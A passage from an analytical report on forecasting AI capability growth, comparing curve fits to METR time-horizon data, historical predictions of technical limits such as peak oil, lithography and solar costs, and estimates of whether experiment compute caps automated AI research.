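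The single sigmoid's prediction of where time horizons would level off proved wrong within months, and changes to METR's measurements don't explain the gap between the predicted ceiling and later readings. METR had expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 in the meantime, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon only from 289 to 320 minutes. A correction that March lowered recent readings by up to 20 per cent. Neither adjustment is nearly large enough to account for the gap. Measurement error is unlikely to explain it either, because Kwa and colleagues found that most of it affects all models in the same direction. If METR's tasks make every model look too capable, they also inflated the readings used to calculate the ceiling.

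In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander put the fit first in a list of trends that experts had wrongly expected to flatten. He showed that the next model's result was far above the curve. He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but sees no reason why that should happen just when someone analyses it. Sandberg and colleagues had found the same bias towards placing the flattening near the present in their simulated epidemic.

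That criticism of the curve is fair, but it applies less to the paper's stated purpose. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that adding one parameter and changing the fitting criterion could produce an inflection point in the past, and the later readings don't weaken that result. The version they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning repeats the disclaimer in its abstract but has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The later readings count against that title, because horizons more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

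### Base capability times reasoning capability

The more elaborate model needs a separate verdict. Ge and colleagues divide capability into two parts. Base capability comes mainly from a model's size and data. Reasoning capability comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They multiply the two:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

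Base capability b and reasoning r are both logistic functions of release date, and r counts only for reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ scale their contributions. In the fit, base capability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026.

On this account, growth from larger models and more data slowed once further scaling became too expensive, and gains from reasoning came in time to keep the overall trend going. Kwa and colleagues had suggested something similar, that the faster growth since 2024 might come from training models to act over many steps and could be a one-time gain. But they thought such training was more likely to speed up the long-run trend.

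To support the idea, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of k logistic curves with inflection points at α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2. Well below its inflection point, each curve grows almost exactly like e^x, so before time 0 the product grows like e^(kx). As each curve levels off, the coefficient of x in the exponent falls by one. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

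With three curves and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the product develops like this:

| Time | Share of the ceiling | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000000004 | |
| 4 | 0.000003 | 81,000-fold |
| 8 | 0.009 | 2,900-fold |
| 12 | 0.49 | 56-fold |
| 16 | 0.98 | 2-fold |

On a chart with a linear axis, the curve would look flat until about time 8 and then shoot up, even though its percentage growth rate falls the whole time. The curve is a product of logistic curves, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, and each of those falls from the start.

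Growth in METR's data has sped up. Horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 129 days from METR's data since 2023. A plain product of sigmoids can't speed up like this. The fitted model can, because the "1 +" in its formula keeps the reasoning term at 1 for older models and the term starts to grow only when reasoning arrives. The theorem therefore gives less support to the fitted model than it seems to. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has verified the assumption that the parts multiply.

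The two-part model's projection stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, so earlier measurements can hardly show which is better. They do suggest that both were too low. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 5 hours in February 2026 and about 8 hours in early July. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. METR's trend line would give even lower figures, because o3 was above it.

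The formula also limits how much further the two-part curve can rise. On 6 June 2026, r is at half its maximum, so the reasoning term can at most double. Base capability is past its halfway point, so it can't double. Together they allow less than a fourfold increase, which puts the ceiling below about 32 hours. Claude Mythos Preview may already have passed that ceiling, but its result was measured only as "16 hours or more", so we can't tell.

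The speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's internal data also counts against a plateau in mid-2026, though only for one company.

Even a clear continuation of the trend wouldn't refute the general idea, because a defender could add a third component, such as AI assistance in research. Ge and colleagues say that progress levels off in their model only if there is no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that the data can't show whether to expect one. Alexander describes the same pattern in air speed records. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each reached a limit, but the record kept rising until, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, nobody had enough reason to develop a successor. Nobody could have predicted from a curve fitted to the propeller years how many more kinds of engine people would invent, or when they would stop paying for them.

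### The range of the measuring instrument

The time horizon has no theoretical maximum, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure in practice. To measure a horizon of 40 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some the model completes and some it fails. Kwa and colleagues explain that such tasks are hard to produce because skilled people must spend days on each one, and realistic long tasks often need a human to judge the result.

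The longest tasks in the 2026 suite take a person about 30 hours, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. A model that can do 20-hour tasks and one that can do 200-hour tasks might both appear as "16 hours or more", so the suite couldn't show whether progress levelled off or suddenly accelerated above 16 hours. Malo and colleagues followed METR's rule of leaving out models above 16 hours when they fitted their trend, so their doubling time of 129 days doesn't cover progress beyond that point.

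METR's November 2026 update found gains on checkable tasks but no useful designs for new evaluations. A single curve would also hide the difference if progress continued on one kind of work while another kind held it back.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found it close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes.

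Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results better than METR's kind of model did on tasks it had not been fitted to. The improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. That period comes just before base capability slows down in Ge and colleagues' account, so part of the shape they attribute to two technologies may come from the choice of tasks.

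Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their analysis also scores each AI model's ability on an arbitrary scale, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons. The steady rise in METR's chart therefore seems to reflect how models really perform on these tasks, even where hours are a doubtful unit for measuring it.

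Whether a curve has an inflection point can depend on the scale. A logistic curve in hours has one, but the logarithm of that curve has none, because the slope decreases from the start. The inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore depends on the choice to measure in hours as much as on AI progress. A true ceiling, though, would appear on either scale.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI could become unusually steep or flat beyond 30 hours. If 60-hour tasks were far harder for AI than 30-hour tasks, horizons would appear to level off even though ability kept rising at the same pace. If they were barely harder, horizons would jump without any breakthrough.

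The human times are also uncertain. METR used an expert's estimate for 29 per cent of the tasks because it had no usable timing of people doing the work. These gaps are concentrated among the longest tasks, where a plateau might appear. In the discussion of Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistician who works with METR recalled that there were successful human timings for only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

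### A curve that reaches infinity

Some forecasters have made the opposite error. In 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to the time horizons:

H = C / (t_s − t)^q

Here t is the date, C is a constant and q determines how abruptly the curve rises. As t approaches t_s, the denominator shrinks to zero and the horizon H becomes infinite, a point mathematicians call a singularity. The fitted value of t_s was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3.

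An AI system could have an infinite 50 per cent horizon and still fail at many things. Kwa and colleagues point out that the horizon would be infinite by definition if the system could complete every task that human experts can, with at least a 50 per cent success rate. The question is whether the data gave any reason to expect an infinite horizon by a particular date.

The hyperbola seemed to fit much better than the exponential. With q = 2, its total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. A second contributor found in the code that the first had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared their errors on the raw horizons. When the second contributor fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential was also clearly better when both were fitted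 to the logarithms. The first contributor agreed and corrected the post.

This is the same unequal comparison that made the single sigmoid look so good, but it led to the opposite forecast. In both cases, an analyst fitted the favoured curve to the quantity used for scoring and compared it with an exponential fitted to something else. The rebuttal also included a warning about its own result. A curve that accelerates much faster than an exponential looked almost identical on the data so far, and a sigmoid had a lower error than either.

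Moss compared such shapes more evenly by building them all into one statistical model of METR's task results. He tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons; a quadratic curve and a power law, which both accelerated when fitted; and a path that levels off. The four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI would reach a 50 per cent horizon of one month of work.

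| Path of ability | Average estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | |

Each interval is only one to two years wide, but it assumes that the analyst has chosen the right path. Someone who saw just one row would overestimate how much can be learned from the data. Moss also tried a path with a singularity. His estimate of its date hardly moved from the one he had assumed before looking at the data, so the readings contained almost no information about the date.

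Others think the record favours one shape. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5 per cent weight to a faster-than-exponential fit of METR's horizons. The choice of measure can change a forecast as much as the choice of curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period, and extrapolating it reaches human level in about 2026 or 2027.

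Moss had left the older models, back to GPT-2, out of his main analysis. A METR researcher replied that including them would probably favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. When Moss added them, all four paths fitted poorly around a visible bend in the data just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their scores for predicting held-out results moved even closer together.

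## How have past predictions of technical limits turned out?

Curves fitted to AI data can't show where progress will level off, so forecasters often look to the history of other technologies, where people on both sides of the argument find examples. Solar power and computer chips went far beyond the limits experts had predicted. But the speed record for aircraft has stood since 1976, and processor clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s. To learn from these cases, one has to ask why each limit held or was overcome, and whether progress continued by another route.

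### Two forecasts of peak oil

M. King Hubbert (1956), a geologist at Shell, predicted in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* when oil production would peak in the United States and the world. He started from the facts that production of a finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero, and that the area under the production curve equals the total amount produced. An estimate of that total therefore rules out most possible curves.

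Hubbert estimated that the United States had a total of 150 billion barrels of oil, including the 52.5 billion already extracted. He found it almost impossible to draw a production curve with that total that didn't peak in about 1965. Adding 50 billion barrels moved the peak only to about 1970. For the world, he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a maximum output two and a half times the rate at the time, which put the peak at about 2000.

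American oil output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, and then declined for 38 years (Deming 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). Hubbert's world forecast was much less accurate. His curve peaked at 12.5 billion barrels a year (Oil & Gas Journal, *World peak oil production still years away*), but actual output in 2000 was about twice that and still rising.

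One reason for the difference is that the American forecast came later in the life of the resource. The United States had used about a third of its estimated oil, so even a large error in the total changed the date of the peak by only a few years. The world had used only about 7 per cent of its estimated oil and gas. Hubbert also thought that world production had passed an inflection point in 1951 or 1952, after which the yearly increases would shrink, but they kept growing until the 1973 oil crisis. He had placed the slowdown close to the present, as happened in the simulated epidemic of Sandberg and colleagues.

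Hubbert later made the opposite mistake by overestimating demand. According to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, he raised his estimate of the world's total to about 2,000 billion barrels and predicted that output would peak at 40 billion barrels a year in about 1995. Output never came near that level, because consumption grew much more slowly after the price rises of the 1970s. Slower growth left more oil for later, which postponed the peak. Other forecasters kept predicting a peak. Campbell and Laherrère, for instance, said in 1998 that world production would start an irreversible decline shortly after 2000.

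American oil output eventually exceeded its predicted limit too. It reached a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, then rose to 4.0 billion in 2018 and 4.5 billion in 2019, mainly because drillers had learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Hubbert had counted only oil that producers could extract by the methods of the 1950s. He expected those methods to improve, but correctly thought that no improvement in the next 10 or 15 years would move the peak.

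Deming thinks the later recovery in American oil output refuted Hubbert's theory. Oil & Gas Journal, writing before output passed its old peak, called the American forecast remarkably accurate and suggested that Hubbert might say he had meant only conventional onshore oil. Both verdicts are defensible, depending on the period a forecast covers. The shortage of easily extracted oil was a permanent limit, in the sense used here, for a forecast covering 1970 to 2000, but a removable one for a forecast that ran to 2020.

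Hubbert's own paper contained an example of how extrapolating from past production can fail. Oil production in Illinois peaked soon after 1905, when prospectors relied on rocks visible at the surface, and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring the state with seismographs, and production reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first. A curve fitted to the early Illinois data would have missed nearly all of the oil from this second rise.

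### The smallest line that light can print

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The smaller the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) studied the machines that print these patterns, called optical aligners, and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry. Since 1977, experts had confidently predicted that the technology would soon reach its limit.

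They based the prediction on a law of optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that reflects the quality of the lens, the resist and the production process. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1 and NA to be at most about 0.167. They doubted that aligners could use light with a wavelength much below 240 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Dividing 240 by 0.167 gives a smallest feature of about 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 microns. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, so the experts expected one of them to replace light during the 1980s.

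The figure of 0.167 came from a calculation based on depth of focus, the range of distances over which the image stays sharp. Some depth is necessary because a wafer is never perfectly flat. Doubling the numerical aperture (NA) halves the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, because depth of focus equals 0.5 × wavelength / NA². With k₁ at 1, the ratio of depth of focus to smallest feature is 0.5/NA. Chip makers wanted a ratio of 3, which gives an NA of 0.5/3, or 0.167.

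Chip makers then learned to work with much less margin. By the early 1990s the best needed a ratio of only about 1, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. The aligners of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to raise the aperture of such designs above 0.167. Aligners with glass lenses went on sale in 1978, and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, made a series of advances in lens design. Better resists and tighter control of production lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings.

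Putting these values into the Rayleigh criterion shows how far the supposed limit moved, even with no change in the shortest wavelength:

| Assumptions | k₁ | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical aligner, late 1970s | 1.0 | 436 | 0.167 | 2.61 |
| Limit predicted in the late 1970s | 1.0 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Larger lens, smaller focus margin | 1.0 | 240 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
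| Better factory process as well | 0.8 | 240 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Best research conditions | 0.5 | 240 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The law held throughout, but the experts put the wrong numbers into it. Two of those numbers described the practice of their own day. Lens size, which they had treated as a constraint, became a driver of growth.

When Henderson wrote, experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 microns and expected it to end the technology's lead within three or four years, but that forecast failed too. Resor, writing in the trade press, recalls a later industry roadmap with no optical lithography after the 0.13-micron generation, and says companies soon abandoned that plan. The trade site SemiWiki reports that optical methods reached about 14 nanometres, though that figure names a chip generation whose features were mostly larger. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength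 of 13.5 nanometres, entered mass production only around 2019, some forty years after the first predictions.

Electron beams and X-rays offered better resolution than optical methods but failed to displace them. The engineer Fabian Pease notes that researchers had used electron beams to make a 10-nanometre feature within a few years of 1960, and that the electron-beam and X-ray programmes cost many millions of dollars. But electron beams were slow, and X-rays needed fragile masks and very expensive sources. The resolution needed to compete also kept increasing. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners for features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

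Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's research on disk drives, published in the early 1990s, which found that individual components often improved dramatically after people thought they had nearly reached their limits. Christensen also found that a company's prediction of a limit could be self-fulfilling. If managers decided that a component had reached its limit, they moved their engineers to its replacement, and the old component stopped improving. When a component's progress levelled off at one company, the cause might therefore have been how the company allocated its resources more than the physics of magnetic storage.

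### Assumed floors for solar power

Forecasts of solar power erred by a much larger margin and had less basis in physics. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues examined projections from the combined models of energy, the economy and the climate that governments use to plan climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and all were below 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

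If a cost falls by 2.6 per cent a year, 77 per cent of it remains after ten years. At 6 per cent a year, 54 per cent remains, and at 15 per cent a year, about 20 per cent remains.

Many of these models included a *floor cost*, below which the price of solar systems could never fall. Way and colleagues collected floor costs that modellers had reported between 1997 and 2020. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for any such floor.

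The modellers had a practical reason for adding cost floors. Many models used Wright's law, by which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If such a model picks the cheapest energy system and takes future costs into account, it will add solar panels very quickly, because adding them makes them cheaper. To prevent this, modellers limited deployment and how far costs could fall. Readers could easily mistake those limits for findings about solar panels.

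The teams called their results projections and didn't intend them as forecasts. But better forecasts were possible with what was known at the time. A forecast published in 2010 applied Wright's law without these restrictions and came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models did.

Forecasts of new solar capacity were wrong in a similar way. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart of projections from successive World Energy Outlooks, the International Energy Agency's annual reports. They repeatedly projected that yearly installations would level off at about their current rate, but installations kept climbing. According to Way and colleagues, global energy production from solar panels grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for three decades.

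No law of physics prevented prices from falling further. Solar panels need materials, land and labour, so some lowest possible cost must exist, but nobody knew what it was. The incentive to keep cutting costs was strong, because governments subsidised early installations and each fall in cost opened a larger market.

### Clock speeds and the airspeed record

The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors, meaning the number of steps they can take in a second, rose from about 33 million in 1990 to 3.8 billion, or 3.8 gigahertz, in 2004. Intel had hoped that the design behind the 3.8-gigahertz chip would eventually reach 10 gigahertz, but it gave up on a 4-gigahertz version that same year. Nearly two decades later, its fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

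Here the forecasters had expected too much, and physics explains most of the error. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, a pattern now called *Dennard scaling*. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink every length by a factor of 1.4. C and V both fall by 1.4, and f can rise by 1.4. Power per transistor then halves, because V counts twice. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

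This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and at room temperature the leakage rises about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from the voltage at which the transistor switches on. By the mid-2000s, leakage from further cuts would have wasted too much power. If V stays the same in the calculation above, power per transistor no longer falls, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation, so after five generations it would be 32 times as high.

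Even so, the barrier at a few gigahertz is partly economic. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 8 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen or liquid helium. Few customers would pay for such cooling, so heat still limits clock speeds in affordable computers.

Chip makers used the extra transistors to add cores, which let a processor work on several tasks at once. They began selling desktop processors with two cores in 2005, and later ones had many more. Graphics processors have thousands of simple units working in parallel. How much this helps depends on the task. Under Amdahl's law, if 5 per cent of a program has to run step by step, adding cores can never make it more than 20 times faster. Progress slowed sharply for long calculations that had to be done in strict order. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to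 divide among many units, so the compute available for AI kept growing while clock speeds barely rose.

The airspeed record held for different reasons. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set it in July 1976 at about 3,530 kilometres an hour. Engineers could build faster craft. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane, had flown at more than 7,000 kilometres an hour in 1967, but it doesn't hold the record because a bomber carried it into the air. In 2004 an uncrewed NASA aircraft, the X-43A, flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound.

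Flying faster is expensive, partly because the air striking an aircraft heats up roughly with the square of the aircraft's speed. At the SR-71's record speed, the air reaches about 400 degrees Celsius, which is why the plane's builders used titanium. But the speed record stopped rising because almost nobody wanted to pay for faster aircraft. Satellites could photograph other countries without risking a pilot, and airlines did better by offering cheaper seats than faster flights. Air travel grew enormously even though airliners kept cruising at about the same speed as in the 1960s.

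An earlier limit in aviation was predicted correctly. Henderson mentions research by the historian Edward Constant on engineers who used fundamental physics to work out the limits of piston engines in advance. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. The engineers were right, and some of them turned to jets because of this limit. A forecaster who assumed that it applied to all aeroplanes would have been badly wrong.

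### How a limit gives way

In several of these cases, people found a substitute for the scarce thing. Shale oil replaced oil from conventional wells, the turbojet replaced the propeller, and parallel cores replaced faster ones. In others, people changed the surrounding system so that it needed less of the scarce thing, as chip makers did when they learned to print with a shallower depth of focus. Both routes take research, which raises the question of why anyone works on the scarce part rather than something else.

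John Hicks argued in 1932 that expensive labour spurs inventions that save labour. Later economists, including W. E. G. Salter, objected that a company wants to reduce its total costs, so a pound saved on machinery is as good as a pound saved on wages. On this view, higher wages give inventors no special reason to focus on saving labour.

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that because companies always want to cut costs, that desire can't explain which problem they attack next. They can't search in every direction at once, so he looked for *focusing devices*, circumstances that direct inventors towards one problem out of many. The most common was an imbalance between connected steps of production, which draws attention to what he called "the most restrictive constraint".

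His examples come mostly from nineteenth-century workshops. In the early 1890s, bicycle manufacturers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a new tool that was much faster than the drills they used for the inside. They could not get the full benefit until they also adopted a drill with a channel for oil, which cooled the cutting edge and cleared the chips. In the Bessemer process for making steel, the lining at the bottom of the converter wore out after one to three batches, and the vessel had to cool before a worker could climb in to repair it. Alexander Holley designed a removable bottom, so the expensive equipment around the converter no longer stood idle during repairs.

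Solving one bottleneck often creates another. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited tools made of a new alloy, high-speed steel, that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of 18 to 22 feet for heavy cuts. Existing machines could not stand the strain or run their other parts fast enough, so the rest of the machine now limited cutting speed. Manufacturers soon redesigned the frames, gears and controls. Similarly, in the eighteenth-century English cotton industry, a faster loom created a shortage of thread. The spinning machines that ended that shortage created a shortage of weavers, which led to the power loom.

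In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, the historian Thomas Hughes described the same pattern in whole systems. He used the term *reverse salient* for a component that lags behind the others and holds back the system. The term comes from the military, where it means a section of an advancing front line that has fallen behind. Engineers turn a reverse salient into what Hughes called critical problems, which are defined precisely enough to solve.

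Hughes's best-known example is the direct-current network that Thomas Edison built in the 1880s. Power is voltage times current, and the loss in a wire grows with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter for the same power. Engineers at the time could not easily change the voltage of direct current, so Edison's stations had to supply it at about the low voltage that lamps needed, and beyond a mile or so the thick copper wires became too expensive. Edison's company saved a good deal of copper by using three wires, but only eased the problem. Alternating current solved it, because a transformer can raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Hughes concluded that a reverse salient that resists correction within one system may give rise to a competing system.

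Competition from a new technology can have a similar focusing effect. Henderson cites work by James Utterback and Linsu Kim on old technologies that improved dramatically once a rival appeared. Household iceboxes improved when electric refrigerators arrived, and gas lighting became so much more efficient that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company. An established technology may have been well below its limit because nobody had needed to improve it.

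### When research fails to remove a limit

Rosenberg pointed out that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they are capable of solving, and some problems resist even intense effort. IBM alone, for example, spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and puts it underground, has been used commercially in oil production for about fifty years. Way and colleagues report that its costs have not fallen at all despite significant effort, and that nuclear power's costs have in some cases risen.

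Progress can also do no more than offset a growing difficulty. Companies have become far better at finding and extracting oil, coal and gas, but they have also used up the deposits that were easiest to reach. After inflation, their prices are close to what they were 140 years ago. Way and colleagues call this running to stand still. AI researchers could face the same problem with training text if each new way of producing data only makes up for the better sources they have already used.

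Research also needs someone who gains from it. The makers of bicycle hubs could see which operation was slow and would earn more as soon as they sped it up. A faster aircraft had no comparable buyer after 1976. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, rose and fell along almost exactly the symmetrical curve that Hubbert's followers would expect. But the state still has plenty of it, according to an analysis by the geologist Peter McCabe that Deming cites. Output fell because customers switched to other fuels, though the production figures alone look the same as if the coal had run out.

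Timing can matter as much as the eventual result. American oil output took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak, and a country planning its energy supply in 1975 would have gained little from knowing that this would eventually happen. The lithography industry kept extending its limit in time to avoid halting chip production, because several parts of the system could still be improved. By the mid-2000s, designers of fast processors had little comparable room to lower voltage, because doing so increased current leakage caused by the thermal behaviour of electrons, which no manufacturer could change.

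### A record of memorable mistakes

The cases in this history lean towards limits that gave way, but they don't show that most limits do, because a failed prediction by confident experts makes a better story than a correct one. Alexander chose his examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* to make fun of premature predictions of a plateau. Henderson chose optical lithography because its long life was unexpected. Rosenberg himself warned that historical examples prove nothing on their own.

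Selective retelling can make predictions of limits seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose that experts made 100 such predictions and 80 came true. If writers retell half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear about 10 failures and 4 successes. They will conclude that about 70 per cent of such predictions fail, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that hoped-for improvements often fail to arrive. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries belong to a small group whose costs fall exponentially. Rosenberg observes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates. Few people publish histories of materials that never improved as researchers hoped. But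 a constant cost is not the same as a predicted limit, so we can't calculate the missing success rate from these observations.

Some technical limits may seem to have held only because people abandoned the technology before finding out how far it could go. Henderson points out that if X-ray or electron-beam machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have written that optical lithography reached the limit set by the wavelength of light, just as physics predicted. That account would have been persuasive but wrong, because optical lithography had decades left.

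Whether a prediction came true also depends on what one counts. The same events can support either verdict:

| Case | Counting the component | Counting the wider capability |
|---|---|---|
| American oil | Conventional output peaked in 1970 | Total output passed the old peak in 2018 |
| Optical lithography | Mirror-based aligners stayed near an aperture of 0.167 | Light printed ever smaller features for decades |
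| Piston engines | Propeller speeds levelled off | Jets and rockets flew several times faster |
| Clock speed | Rose little after 2004 | Parallel chips kept adding computing power |
| Airspeed record | Unbroken since 1976 | Air travel became far cheaper and more common |
| Pennsylvania anthracite | Output collapsed | Other fuels met the demand |

The right-hand column nearly always looks better, partly because the broader capability can be chosen afterwards. When a component stalls, some broader capability has usually kept improving, so a believer in progress can usually claim to have been right. A sceptic can likewise choose a component narrow enough to have stalled. A narrow component can still matter, since cheaper tickets don't help a person who needs to cross the Atlantic in two hours. To be testable, a prediction has to name the capability and the date in advance.

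The 2,905 solar projections are closer to a fair test than most of this history. For that comparison, Way and colleagues used every projection for which they had the data, so they could not select only the ones that were badly wrong, and each projection specified a number and a period. But all of them were about solar power, which is famous for beating expectations. Similar projections for nuclear power would probably have been too optimistic.

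## Does computing power for experiments cap automated AI research?

The experts who underestimated optical lithography had the right law but put the wrong numbers into it. The dispute over compute in AI research is harder to settle. People disagree about the elasticity of substitution, σ, and about whether the formula should combine labour with compute itself or with the number of large experiments that the compute makes possible.

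Whether computing power for experiments caps automated AI research matters most if AI systems learn to do all of a researcher's work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much labour that would add. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI model generates roughly 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that compute could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

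The chips available for experiments would not multiply in the same way. If progress kept accelerating anyway, without new hardware, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

### Estimating σ from company records

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices AI companies had already made. The cheaper compute becomes relative to wages, the more of it a cost-minimising company will use per employee, and σ determines how much more:

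ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line on a chart of the two logarithms is σ.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Eleven of the observations were of DeepMind. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They had reliable average wages from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

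This first equation leaves out something that may matter. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore wrote a second version, in which research depends on the number of "near-frontier" experiments, K divided by the compute used for training, T. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

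If researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. As long as that fraction stays the same over time, it multiplies the number of experiments by a constant and doesn't affect how fast that number grows.

The two versions gave opposite answers. The table also includes some of Whitfill and Wu's checks, with standard errors from simulations in brackets.

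| Data used | σ between labour and compute | σ between labour and frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

An elasticity of 2.58 makes compute and labour strong substitutes. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, companies would use about 380 times as much compute per employee. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and frontier experiments perfect complements. For the full sample, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 1.3 to 3.9 in the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 in the second, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the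 disagreement.

The first result is also less stable than the second. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but one way of calculating the price of compute lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. An elasticity of 2.58 implies no ceiling on output, while 0.89 implies a remote one, at a little over 300 times the starting output if the weights are equal.

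### One history, two elasticities

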